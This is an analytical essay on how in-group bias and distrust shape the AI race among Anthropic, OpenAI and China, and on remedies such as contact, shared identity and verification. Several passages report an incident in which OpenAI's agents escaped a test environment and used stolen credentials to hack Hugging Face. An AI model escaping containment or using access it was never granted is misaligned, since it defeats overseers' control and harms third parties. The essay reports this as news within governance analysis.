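A few days before Amodei's essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, said that both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were locked in a race. City AM quotes him as saying, "They believe no one else will act responsibly."

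That is one former employee's description of his colleagues, but Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attributes a similar belief to the leaders of AI companies in general. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted under the name So8res (2026), he writes that they admit superintelligence might destroy humanity and excuse themselves by saying they can race more safely than the competition.

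If people at each company overrate their own caution, they can end up racing even if they do not care about money or who wins. Suppose two equally careful laboratories would each have a 20% chance of causing a disaster if they built powerful AI alone. If both race, haste raises the chance to 25%, whoever wins. Each laboratory wrongly estimates its own risk at 10% and its rival's at 30%, plus five points for haste in a race. If it drops out, it expects a 30% risk. If it races with an even chance of winning, it expects a 25% risk, the average of 15% and 35%. Each therefore expects racing to cut the risk by five points, but racing actually raises it from 20% to 25%.

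This differs from the enmity in the 2013 racing model, where teams took risks because they minded losing. It can also persist even when a company is sincere about safety, so that company could still make the race worse.

Some developers are more careful than others. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral and moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth. A company that ranks well has some grounds for thinking its rivals would do worse. To separate sound judgement from bias, researchers could ask staff at every large developer to estimate the risk from each company's work, including their own. If most rated their own employer the safest, many would have to be wrong.

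Even that result would need careful interpretation, because people choose where to work. Someone who thinks Anthropic is the most careful developer is more likely to apply there, so its staff could rate it highly even if working there hadn't changed their views. Researchers could address this by surveying people before and after they change employers. If an engineer's opinion of OpenAI fell soon after she left it for a competitor, and she had learned nothing new about its safety work, favouritism would be a likely reason.

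### A slowdown that keeps China behind

In his essay, Amodei treats China as more of an out-group than his American competitors. He calls a Chinese lead a grave danger, but asks the competitors to slow down with him. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he finds the danger "more asserted than demonstrated" and asks which capabilities a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long. He also thinks this concern about who leads contradicts Amodei's warning that advanced AI could escape human control, because an American lead would not put Americans in charge of an AI that had escaped.

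Some reasons for Amodei's position do not depend on nationality. He worries about AI in the hands of "authoritarian powers", which is an objection to how a government rules. His company also competes with Chinese developers and gains commercially when they cannot buy the best chips. And an American company would need its government's approval for much of what a joint slowdown with Chinese laboratories would involve.

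Favouritism could still affect how much evidence Amodei and others demand before they call a foreign lead dangerous. Researchers could test this by asking American developers how they would view a lead by a French, a Chinese or an American company, all equally strong and with the same safety record. A developer worried only about authoritarian government should fear the French lead no more than the American one. The July index's three failing grades went to one company each from the United States, China and Europe, so the comparison is somewhat realistic.

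### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, launched a public statement against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

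According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the Center for AI Safety made three charges against Anthropic. It said the company had presented self-improving AI to investors as an advantage while warning the public about it, had in February dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. All three charges concern conduct that outsiders can check against share documents, the company's published policy and lobbying records, so a person could believe them without any feeling about Anthropic as a group.

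The statement is also not an attack by one developer on another. The site displays about 90 signatories and lists none as a current employee of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Safety researchers such as Soares signed it, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Constantin quotes Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, as saying that "people in this coalition disagree on almost everything".

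It is odder that the signatories single out Anthropic, since they acknowledge in their preamble that its rivals are racing too. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the founder and the president of the Future of Life Institute, both signed, although Anthropic was not among the companies that failed the institute's index four months earlier. The signatories explain that Anthropic alone presents itself as a safety company and uses that reputation to advance its ambitions. This charge of hypocrisy can be fair even if other developers are more dangerous.

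Another possible reason is that Anthropic is close to the people criticising it. In some experiments people compete harder with insiders than with outsiders, and safety campaigners and Anthropic seek the attention of the same politicians and young researchers. But the timing also suits anyone who wants publicity, since the share sale was the largest on record. If the campaigners are reacting mainly to closeness, they should criticise a less familiar company less harshly for breaking similar promises. OpenAI's share sale, if it goes ahead, would allow a rough comparison.

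Anthropic answers this kind of criticism by arguing that it matters who builds AI and how. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that a developer can change the size of the risks through its safeguards, training methods and willingness to hold a model back. He also sets out principles for legislation and lists steps the company has taken voluntarily. This is a defence of taking part in AI development, but it does not by itself rebut the charge that Anthropic loosened its commitments.

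In September the interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he believed AI could kill all humans. So8res recounts that Amodei insisted Coxon had not been concerned mainly with Anthropic, and that Coxon rejected this reading almost immediately. Someone who judges his own group kindly would probably take a criticism as mostly about others, but so would a chief executive two months before a share sale. Private messages would be better evidence than an interview, because Amodei would have less reason to protect the share price in them. The lawsuits that AI companies now face over loss of control could bring some of these messages to light.

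### The dismissals at OpenAI

The dispute at OpenAI began with an accident that the company revealed in July 2026, in which a swarm of its AI agents got out of a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI, to investigate. METR released a detailed report in late August.

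About a month later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Early accounts suggested that some sensitive material might have gone to an outside safety organisation, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). On 9 October the company confirmed the dismissals, citing a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

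The researchers give a different account in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The three said in a letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

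If OpenAI's account is right, the need for secrecy is enough of an explanation. An AI company holds information that competitors and hackers would pay for, and it cannot let each employee decide what outsiders may see. Nobody outside the company can judge whether that account is right without knowing what the three shared, and OpenAI has not said.

OpenAI's record also suggests that it doesn't treat all overseers as outsiders. It invited METR in, and the Future of Life Institute had ranked it first for risk assessment in July, partly because it worked with a range of external testers. However, a company may welcome evaluators on terms it controls and still resent an employee who deals with them more freely. The employee may feel that she and the evaluators belong to the same profession, while her managers may think she is taking company business outside.

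Comparing how a company punishes similar breaches would show whether it treats outside overseers as an out-group. Suppose one employee sends an unapproved document to an evaluator and another sends an equally sensitive one to a cloud supplier. If the company dismisses the first employee and only warns the second, it is treating the evaluator as more of an outsider than the supplier. If it dismisses both, its concern is probably secrecy. A trusted third party, such as a court or a regulator, would have to make the comparison, because the company will not publish its disciplinary files.

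Whatever the motive for the dismissals, they may discourage contact with overseers. The three researchers fear that the way the company talked about their case has made employees less willing to disagree openly. An engineer who has read that a colleague lost his job for "talking to METR" might put off answering METR's emails even if he doesn't dislike the organisation.

### Two communities that study AI's dangers

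People who warn about AI are themselves divided. AI safety researchers tend to study loss of control and deception by advanced systems, while AI ethics researchers tend to study present harms such as discrimination. In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one community. About 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two, so contact depends on a small number of people.

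How striking the 80% is depends on the relative sizes of the two communities. If researchers chose co-authors at random, 50% of collaborations would stay within one community with an even split, 68% with a split of 80 to 20, and 82% with a split of 90 to 10. Size alone less easily explains why the links are concentrated in so few papers.

Even if safety and ethics researchers do form separate groups, favouritism may not be the cause. A researcher who measures bias in hiring software and one who tests whether a model hides its intentions need different skills, so each will look for co-authors who have them. An experiment in peer review would test for favouritism more directly. Editors could send the same paper to reviewers from both communities and change only whether the author appears to come from safety or from ethics. If reviewers scored the paper higher when they thought it came from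 their own side, the difference in methods could not explain the higher score.

Despite the divide, the two communities can still act together against a common target. Rumman Chowdhury and Émile Torres, well-known figures on the ethics side, signed the statement against Anthropic alongside the safety researchers Roman Yampolskiy and Stephen Casper. But signing a one-paragraph statement is much easier than writing a paper together, and it did not require either community to accept the other's priorities.

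### When competitors cooperate

Anthropic and OpenAI have cooperated on safety more than Coxon's description of them suggests. In the summer of 2025 each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed so that the testers could see more. They published the results that August as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Anthropic's testers judged that two of OpenAI's models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. They were more critical of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially of how those models responded to requests for help with harmful activities.

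Testers who just favoured their own side would not have praised o3. But each company knew that the other was about to publish its own verdict, which gave both good reason to be polite. The companies could check for a subtler bias by grading transcripts with the models' names hidden, then seeing whether the grades changed once the names were restored. This would come close to a clean test of favouritism, which negotiators cannot run.

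The companies were not on friendly terms commercially. In late July, about a month before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to its Claude models, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, Wired reported. But Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations, so it did not treat OpenAI as an enemy in every respect. It withdrew the access that could help a competitor build products.

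On 5 December 2026 the two companies issued a joint statement on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data secret. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. They told the United States government first and withheld the details. Cooperation required little sacrifice, because both companies rely on the same internet and neither gave up a product by keeping quiet. Informing their own government first is consistent with national parochialism, but also with the ordinary caution of companies that answer to American law. Warning an American bank months before an equally exposed foreign one would be stronger evidence of parochialism.

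Both cases involve two companies in San Francisco. Chinese developers have had no comparable role, and the incident channel between the American and Chinese governments does not include companies. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was missing and that companies on both sides would keep seeking an advantage.

The Paris Call of November 2026 brought more companies together, but they did not split along any obvious group lines. Among five American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed alongside foreign governments, while Google and Meta did not sign. The head of Google DeepMind had supported Amodei's slowdown two months earlier, so dislike of Anthropic poorly explains Google's absence. If favouritism towards fellow developers or compatriots governed these decisions, all five should have made the same choice.

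Companies that sign a common text still plan for emergencies separately. Mengesha finds that the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain clear internal triggers, such as a dangerous capability that obliges the company to add safeguards or withhold a model. The policies include much less about what the companies would do together if those precautions failed. In a crisis, people at different companies might have their most important conversations for the first time, without knowing how the others make decisions. Mengesha attributes this gap to each company's own interests and does not mention group loyalty as a cause.

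Bias could still affect how companies apply one rule that Mengesha describes. Anthropic has proposed that a developer may lower its required safeguards if another developer passes the same capability threshold without them. This protects a careful company from being undercut, but somebody at that company has to decide whether the rival's safeguards are good enough. Outsiders rarely see all of a rival's precautions, so an official who already thinks poorly of the rival could assume the worst about what she can't see and relax her own company's rules too soon. Mengesha wants a public authority to collect each developer's plans for specified scenarios in advance. If the careless rival were American in some scenarios and Chinese in others, with the same evidence in each, the plans would show whether the rival's nationality affected how quickly a company would relax its safeguards.

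## Can contact, shared identity or better information reduce the bias?

In-group favouritism depends partly on what people expect of outsiders and whom they count as insiders, so changing either should weaken it. Psychologists have tried bringing groups together, giving them a common goal or identity, and correcting false beliefs about the other side. Each approach has worked in some experiments, but the effects are usually small. Contact also improves people's view of the individuals they meet more than their view of the whole group, which limits how much meetings between AI experts can improve relations between governments.

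### Contact between groups

In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact between groups reduces prejudice when they have equal status in the situation, share a goal, cooperate to reach it, and have the support of authorities, law or custom. An American and a Chinese engineering team that repaired a fault together, with both governments' approval, would meet all four conditions. Two teams bidding for the same contract would not meet them all, because they would be competing.

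Contact seems to reduce prejudice by changing both knowledge and feelings. *How does intergroup contact reduce prejudice?* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2008) reports that people who have had contact with another group know more about it, feel less anxious about meeting its members and find it easier to see things from their point of view.

Two years earlier, Pettigrew and Tropp's *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* had pooled 515 studies covering 250,089 people in 38 nations. Contact typically reduced prejudice, by an average equivalent to Cohen's *d* of 0.43. Allport's conditions strengthened the effect but were not essential, and the improvement usually extended to the whole out-group. The more rigorous studies found larger effects, which counts against the explanation that the result may arise partly because tolerant people seek out contact.

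A more serious problem is that researchers may not publish disappointing results, or may emphasise whichever outcome turned out best. Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, dealt with this by tracking down experiments that researchers had registered in advance and using only the outcomes they had named as primary. The average effect shrank as reviewers' standards became stricter:

| Review | Evidence | Average effect (Cohen's *d*) |
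|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006 | 515 studies of all kinds | 0.43 |
| Paluck and colleagues, 2019 | 27 experiments | 0.39 |
| Clochard, 2024 | 44 papers | 0.22 |
| Lowe, 2025 | 41 pre-registered experiments | 0.08 |

The last figure is for contact alone and is equivalent to raising the share of people who give a tolerant answer from 50% to 54%. Programmes that combined contact with something else, such as job training, had an average effect of 0.13. Part of the drop comes from stricter coding. For the 13 experiments in both reviews, Lowe's method gives an effect of 0.04, compared with 0.12 for Clochard's.

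Across the experiments, programmes that met Allport's conditions did not have larger effects. In-person programmes that met all four and lasted at least four hours had an average effect of only about 0.05. But the conditions seem to matter when researchers vary them within one experiment. In a cricket league in India, Lowe randomly assigned men to teams of their own caste or of mixed castes, and randomly chose their opponents. Playing alongside men of other castes improved how participants treated them, but playing against them did not and may have worsened it.

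Contact changed people's behaviour towards the individuals they met more than towards the whole group. For example, Salma Mousa assigned Christian footballers in Iraq to all-Christian teams or to teams that included Muslims. Six months after the programme ended, players from the mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims. But Mousa found no detectable effect on whether they visited a restaurant in mainly Muslim Mosul or attended a mixed social event.

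Friendships formed through contact can last, but wider changes in attitude may fade. Hindu and Muslim boys in India who attended a two-week camp together still had more friends from the other religion a year later. Norwegian recruits who shared rooms with women during an eight-week boot camp held more egalitarian views afterwards, but the difference had disappeared six months later.

In the racing example where a developer needed to trust its rival at 0.57 to hold back, it trusted outsiders at 0.52 and therefore raced. If contact raised that trust by four points, to 0.56, the developer would still race. Effects on relationships with the people met were 0.14 to 0.2 standard deviations larger than effects on attitudes to the whole group, so trust in those people would rise by about 11 to 14 points. A negotiator might therefore trust her counterpart enough to hold back if he decided whether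 his company raced, but still distrust the company.

This is only an illustration, because the experiments measured prejudice and friendship, not trust in promises about AI. They mostly studied contact across lines of caste, religion, immigration status and political party, rather than between officials of rival states. Half of the programmes lasted an hour or less, and half introduced each participant to only one member of the other group. Contact could have a stronger effect on diplomats who meet for years, but they also meet as opponents, as the rival cricket teams did.

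### Meetings between Chinese and Western experts

The International Dialogues on AI Safety come closer to Allport's conditions than official negotiations do, because the participants have similar standing in their field and work together to write a joint statement. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started the dialogues in October 2023. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the group has met five times, near Oxford and then in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

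Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* reports that 24 participants signed a list of five red lines for AI in Beijing in March 2024. The list covers autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, cyberattacks, deception and help with developing weapons. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes how participants in Venice that September proposed ways to enforce the red lines and prepare for emergencies. In their 2026 London statement, participants warned that people with little technical skill would soon be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states could manage before.

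A second series of talks, between the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University, began in October 2019. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had reached 14 rounds by June 2026. The two teams wrote a glossary of American and Chinese definitions of AI terms used in national security. The glossary addresses the risk that two governments sign the same sentence but mean different things by it, a problem similar to the differing Israeli and Palestinian readings of "security arrangements".

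Both series continued while official cooperation on AI stalled. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay by Yaqi Li, gives three reasons. The technical risks affect both countries, no established international body assesses them, and many of the researchers know each other from institutions such as Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. The first reason explains little by itself, because climate change also affects both countries and their cooperation on it shrank during Trump's first term. Li's point about funding is more convincing. Climate cooperation relied on leaders' support, whereas private foundations paid for the talks between Brookings and Tsinghua, so neither government could end them by cutting a budget.

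In September 2026, Xiao wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Chinese and American researchers had fewer and fewer opportunities to deal with each other directly. Xiao wants them to be able to do so without fearing that it will make later travel harder. The scheduled dialogues may therefore have survived while the ordinary contact that produces friendships declined.

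The people who attend are probably unusual, too. A scientist who thinks cooperation with China is naive is unlikely to spend two days in Beijing drafting a statement with Chinese colleagues. Agreement among attendees therefore doesn't show that the meetings changed anyone's mind. The organisers could test this by recruiting twice as many willing people as they have room for, choosing attendees from them at random, and comparing the views of those who were chosen and those who weren't a year later.

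It is even harder to tell whether the dialogues have changed policy. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that senior Chinese officials responded enthusiastically when the scientists presented their red lines in Beijing. In July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke publicly about the risk of losing control of AI, his first known mention of it. But DigiChina's *Forum* finds it unclear whether China's leaders share the specific worries of AI safety researchers.

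The dialogues could influence China's leaders through Yao and Xue Lan, who both signed the Beijing statement. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists them among the leaders of China's AI safety institute. But both are prominent enough to have officials' attention without the dialogues.

Experts may also have influenced the channel for AI incidents that the two governments announced in September 2026. The Venice participants had called for emergency preparedness two years earlier, and Xiao had proposed emergency contact points three weeks before the announcement. But OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environment that summer, which gave both governments a reason to want a channel regardless of what the experts wrote. Records of what officials read before drafting the agreement would be better evidence of influence than its similarity to the proposals.

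The influence of unofficial talks is also hard to trace, by design. David Edelman, who takes part in the Brookings series, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments can pick up an idea from such talks or deny any connection to it. An official who borrows an idea may therefore prefer not to say where it came from. Edelman also said that the talks rest on mutual interest, not mutual trust, so their survival is not evidence that they reduced distrust.

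According to China Focus, the people in the United States who attend the dialogues mostly work in different professional circles from those who brief Congress on AI strategy. As with the Iraqi footballers, the meetings may therefore improve relations among participants without affecting the people who make decisions. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings said that official talks matter because they show that China's leaders approve of the discussion. Such support from authorities was one of Allport's conditions.

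### Shared goals at a summer camp

The best-known study of shared goals took place in 1954 at a summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues divided 22 boys of about 11 into two groups, the Eagles and the Rattlers, and had them compete for prizes. The boys raided each other's cabins and burned each other's flags. Eating meals and watching films together did not reduce their hostility.

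The staff then created problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a blocked water supply and a truck that would not start. The boys became friendlier over several days of working together. After the tournament, fewer than one in ten of the friends the boys named were in the other group. By the end of the camp, the share was 23% among the Eagles and 36% among the Rattlers.

Sherif had no comparison camp without the shared tasks, so the passage of time and the end of the tournament may explain some of the improvement. In *The Lost Boys* (2018), the psychologist Gina Perry also used Sherif's records to show how actively the staff steered events. Perry describes an earlier camp, in 1953, where Sherif let the boys make friends before dividing them. They would not turn on each other even when the staff tried to provoke them, and Sherif abandoned the study. The 1953 camp suggests that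 friendships made before a conflict can restrain it, which is encouraging for AI safety because many American and Chinese researchers already work together.

### A larger group to belong to

Shared goals may work by changing whom people count as insiders. According to the common in-group identity model, developed by the psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio, people who come to see two groups as part of a larger one extend their favouritism to the former outsiders. For instance, Spanish and Danish golf fans support the same side when Europe plays the United States in the Ryder Cup. In a 1989 laboratory experiment, Gaertner and colleagues merged pairs of small groups and found that members who thought of themselves as one group were less biased, mainly because they liked the former outsiders more.

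Lowe explains that some psychologists think a good experience with someone from an out-group changes people's view of that group only if they remain aware of the original groups. An American who comes to see a Chinese colleague simply as a fellow scientist may think no better of China. If these psychologists are right, an expert dialogue could do more for relations between the countries by having its members take part as Americans and Chinese people as well as scientists.

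In a 2024 study, Voelkel and colleagues tested 25 ways of reducing hostility between Republicans and Democrats on 32,059 Americans. Emphasising the common identity of the two parties' supporters was among the most effective. This may work less well between Americans and Chinese people, because Republicans and Democrats already share a nationality, while the smallest group that includes all Americans and all Chinese people is not much smaller than humanity.

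Older divisions can also persist among people who share an institution. *Conflicting identities and cooperation between groups* (Espín, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) studied 194 young people at 14 training centres in southern Spain. Some had grown up in foster homes, which carries a stigma there. In a prisoner's dilemma, the longer those from foster homes had attended their centre, the more they favoured partners from it, while the others favoured partners from their own centre less the longer they had attended. Time at the centre never outweighed the older division between the two groups.

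Liu, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism*, looked for people who already identify with humanity as a whole. They define global consciousness as an awareness of how connected and how different people are, together with a will to act morally on humanity's behalf. Their 11,063 participants came from the United States, China, Hong Kong, Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan. In one experiment, participants played a prisoner's dilemma once with a partner from their own society and once with a partner from one of the others. They gave away these shares of their money on average:

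| Global consciousness | To a partner from their own society | To an outsider | Favouritism |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | 58.7% | 56.0% | 2.6 points |
| **Medium** | 53.0% | 48.3% | 4.7 points |
| **Low** | 50.8% | 44.8% | 6.0 points |

People who scored high on global consciousness favoured their own society less than half as much as low scorers did, although the difference is small compared with how much individuals vary (*d* of about 0.23). A separate experiment measured global consciousness about three months before the game, so the questions are unlikely to have influenced how people played. High scorers again showed less favouritism, with 2.2 points compared with 5.3 for low scorers.

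Liu and colleagues measured global consciousness but did not try to change it. People who score high may simply be kinder, since they gave more to insiders as well as outsiders. If so, persuading others to identify with humanity might not make them less biased. The trait is also fairly stable, and about 80% of participants stayed in the same category over eight months. Liu and colleagues believe that people can develop it over a lifetime, but that would be too slow to help with an agreement that governments want next year. Choosing negotiators who already score high might be quicker.

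### AI as a common threat

In 1955 Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell appealed to a shared human identity when they called on people from East and West to discuss nuclear weapons "not as members of this or that nation, continent or creed". In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares the Venice dialogue to the meetings that followed their appeal. Sun Chenghao, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, suggests that China and the United States could see themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors.

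An AI that escaped human control could threaten both countries, just as the blocked water supply affected both groups at Robbers Cave. But the staff there blamed vandals for the damage, so neither group had reason to blame the other. A dangerous AI would have to come from a laboratory, and each government may expect that laboratory to be in the other country.

Thorbecke (2026) observes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that many people regard China itself as the AI safety threat. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks may be another American attempt to contain China. People who already hold either view can hear a warning about a common danger as an accusation or a trick.

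Criminals and terrorists who misuse AI are closer to the vandals at Robbers Cave, because neither government wants them to succeed. The scientists in London made this common threat the subject of their statement. Concordia AI reports that the American side described keeping powerful models from such groups as an aim of the official talks. But each side can still blame the other for making the tools. Scott Bessent, for example, has complained that cyberattackers use Chinese models.

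The escape of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 is a more hopeful example. Xiao writes that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped to contain them. But anyone could download the model, so using it did not require trusting Z.ai with any information or waiting for it to help. An incident that required the two companies to open their systems to each other would be a harder test.

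A threat can also divide people. In some of the experiments De Dreu and colleagues reviewed, groups became more aggressive when chance events could destroy their resources. At Robbers Cave, the boys could see that fixing the water supply required both groups. A government might instead think the best protection from dangerous AI is to build a stronger system first. The common threat would then be another reason to race.

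### Correcting false beliefs about the other side

People often think the other side is more hostile than it is. In 2020 Jeffrey Lees and Mina Cikara found that American Republicans and Democrats overestimated how negatively the other party would view their own party's actions. Participants who learned the real figures became less likely to think the other party mainly wanted to obstruct them. Ruggeri and colleagues (2021), in *The general fault in our fault lines*, found similar errors in 26 countries. They tested the correction in ten of them and found a modest improvement.

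Mernyk and colleagues (2022) found a larger effect in *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence*. Americans estimated the other party's support for violence at roughly three and a half to five and a half times its true level. A brief correction reduced their own support for violence by 34%, and some of the effect remained about a month later. But few had supported violence to begin with, so the drop was small in absolute terms.

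Other researchers have had trouble reproducing such results. Dias and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*, found that corrections did not reliably reduce support for partisan violence or for breaking democratic rules. Yet in Voelkel and colleagues' comparison, corrections were among the most effective ways to reduce support for undemocratic practices. A correction may change a belief but have little effect on behaviour, especially if people have other reasons for how they act.

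Conversation can work better than figures alone. In Florida, canvassers who went door to door asking people to think about the experiences of transgender people raised tolerance by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Later experiments on the same method found effects about half as large. According to Lowe, these conversations had more effect than simply meeting a canvasser from the group in question. But the approach may be riskier between rival states. In the security dilemma experiments, considering the other side's point of view sometimes backfired among American and Chinese participants.

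An early survey experiment, published in January 2019, tested messages about AI itself. As GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes, the researchers told all the respondents that analysts saw an AI arms race beginning between the United States and China. Some then read one of three short news articles:

- A national security official urged the United States to invest heavily and stay ahead.
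- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking appealed for AI that serves all people, in an article that also warned of a catastrophic war.

Only the article with Musk's warning had a clear effect, a 27% reduction in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. None of the articles significantly changed support for cooperating with China. The appeal to common humanity had no clear effect, even though it accompanied the same warning about war. This is weak evidence against such appeals, because the articles also differed in whom they quoted, and a few sentences are unlikely to change how someone sees their place in the world.

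Many respondents saw no conflict between investing more in military AI and cooperating with China. Support for one was almost unrelated to support for the other (a correlation of −0.05). GovAI suggests that future messages explain how military investment makes cooperation less likely. Such messages might reduce support for the investment, but they could also make some people give up on cooperation.

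Accurate information may sometimes increase the fear of a rival. In 2019 GovAI warned that exaggerating China's AI abilities could raise tensions, and cited an estimate that they were about half of America's. By October 2026 the best Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in China Daily. An American who learns this may try harder to stay ahead, as teams in the 2013 racing model did when they learned a rival was close behind.

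Correcting mistaken beliefs about the other side is also harder when the other side is a government. Researchers can correct a Democrat's beliefs about Republicans by surveying Republicans and reporting the answer. They could do the same with publics in different countries, for example by asking Americans to guess how often Chinese people choose international AI rules over national ones, then telling them the figure from the 2025 conjoint experiment, which was about 48%. Americans who had guessed much lower might become more willing to support an agreement. But an American official most needs to know what the Chinese government intends, and no survey can establish that.

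## Which agreements can work between groups that do not trust each other?

Rivals can keep an agreement without trusting each other if each can check what the other does, or if a broken promise would do little harm. American and Soviet leaders relied on checks when they limited their weapons, while the American and Chinese governments' first steps on AI have mostly been promises that would do little harm if broken. A limit on building powerful AI does not yet meet either condition, because cheating could do great harm and nobody has a proven way to detect it.

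### Inspection in place of trust

In 1986, fewer than half of the Bay Area pedestrians who believed a nuclear plan came from Mikhail Gorbachev thought it was fair to their country. In December 1987, Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The US Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

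Reagan's officials could check Soviet compliance themselves instead of relying on Gorbachev's word. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations. Inspectors visited the sites to check the list, watched crews destroy the missiles, and could return at short notice. American inspectors also lived beside a factory in Votkinsk, near the Urals, that had made the banned SS-20 missile. The factory still made the SS-25, a permitted missile with a similar first stage, and the inspectors could X-ray containers leaving the site. Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah. Up to six times a year, American officials could also ask Soviet crews to open the roofs of SS-25 shelters for satellite inspection. Checks like these lower the trust threshold, as early detection did in the racing example.

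The inspections ended in 2001, as scheduled in the treaty. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile after the inspections had ended. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The timing suggests that inspections had helped to preserve the treaty, although US-Russian relations had also worsened for other reasons.

AI is harder to inspect than missiles. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. A finished model fits on a few hard drives. A developer that has kept its chips can restart a forbidden training run on the day it decides to break an agreement, whereas a government that breaks a missile treaty needs years to rebuild its force.

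Bucknall and colleagues found in 2025 that methods for checking how a developer uses its chips were at an early stage. These methods would have to withstand physical tampering or have a backup, such as spot checks on chip shipments. A rival that helped design the checking software could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to fake compliance. The researchers suggest developing the software in the open and paying people who find flaws.

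### Small steps without a treaty

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for rivals to begin cooperating without inspectors or a treaty. One side announces a small concession in advance and explains that it wants to reduce tension. It invites the other side to respond in kind, but carries out the concession on schedule whether or not the other side agrees. The other side can check that the concession has been made, and the first side keeps enough weapons to deter an attack. If the rival responds in kind, the next step can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the first side answers firmly but in proportion, and later tries again.

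Announcing a concession in advance is meant to counter bias. A suspicious government can dismiss a surprise concession as an accident or a trick, but that is harder when its rival stated the purpose and date beforehand and kept to both.

A small step can also provide evidence about the rival. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 46% chance that its rival is reliable and keeps 90% of its promises, and a 54% chance that it is unreliable and keeps 20%. The developer then puts the chance that the rival will keep its next promise at about 52%, which is below the 57% it needed in the earlier racing example. If the rival keeps one small promise, the chance that it is reliable rises to 79%, and the chance that it will keep the next promise rises to about 76%. If it breaks the promise, the chance that it will keep the next one falls to about 27%.

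Testing a rival with small agreements assumes that an unreliable rival breaks small promises as readily as large ones. A cunning rival would keep the small ones and wait for a chance to break a large one. Small agreements are therefore better evidence about a rival that is careless or divided than about one that is planning a single decisive betrayal.

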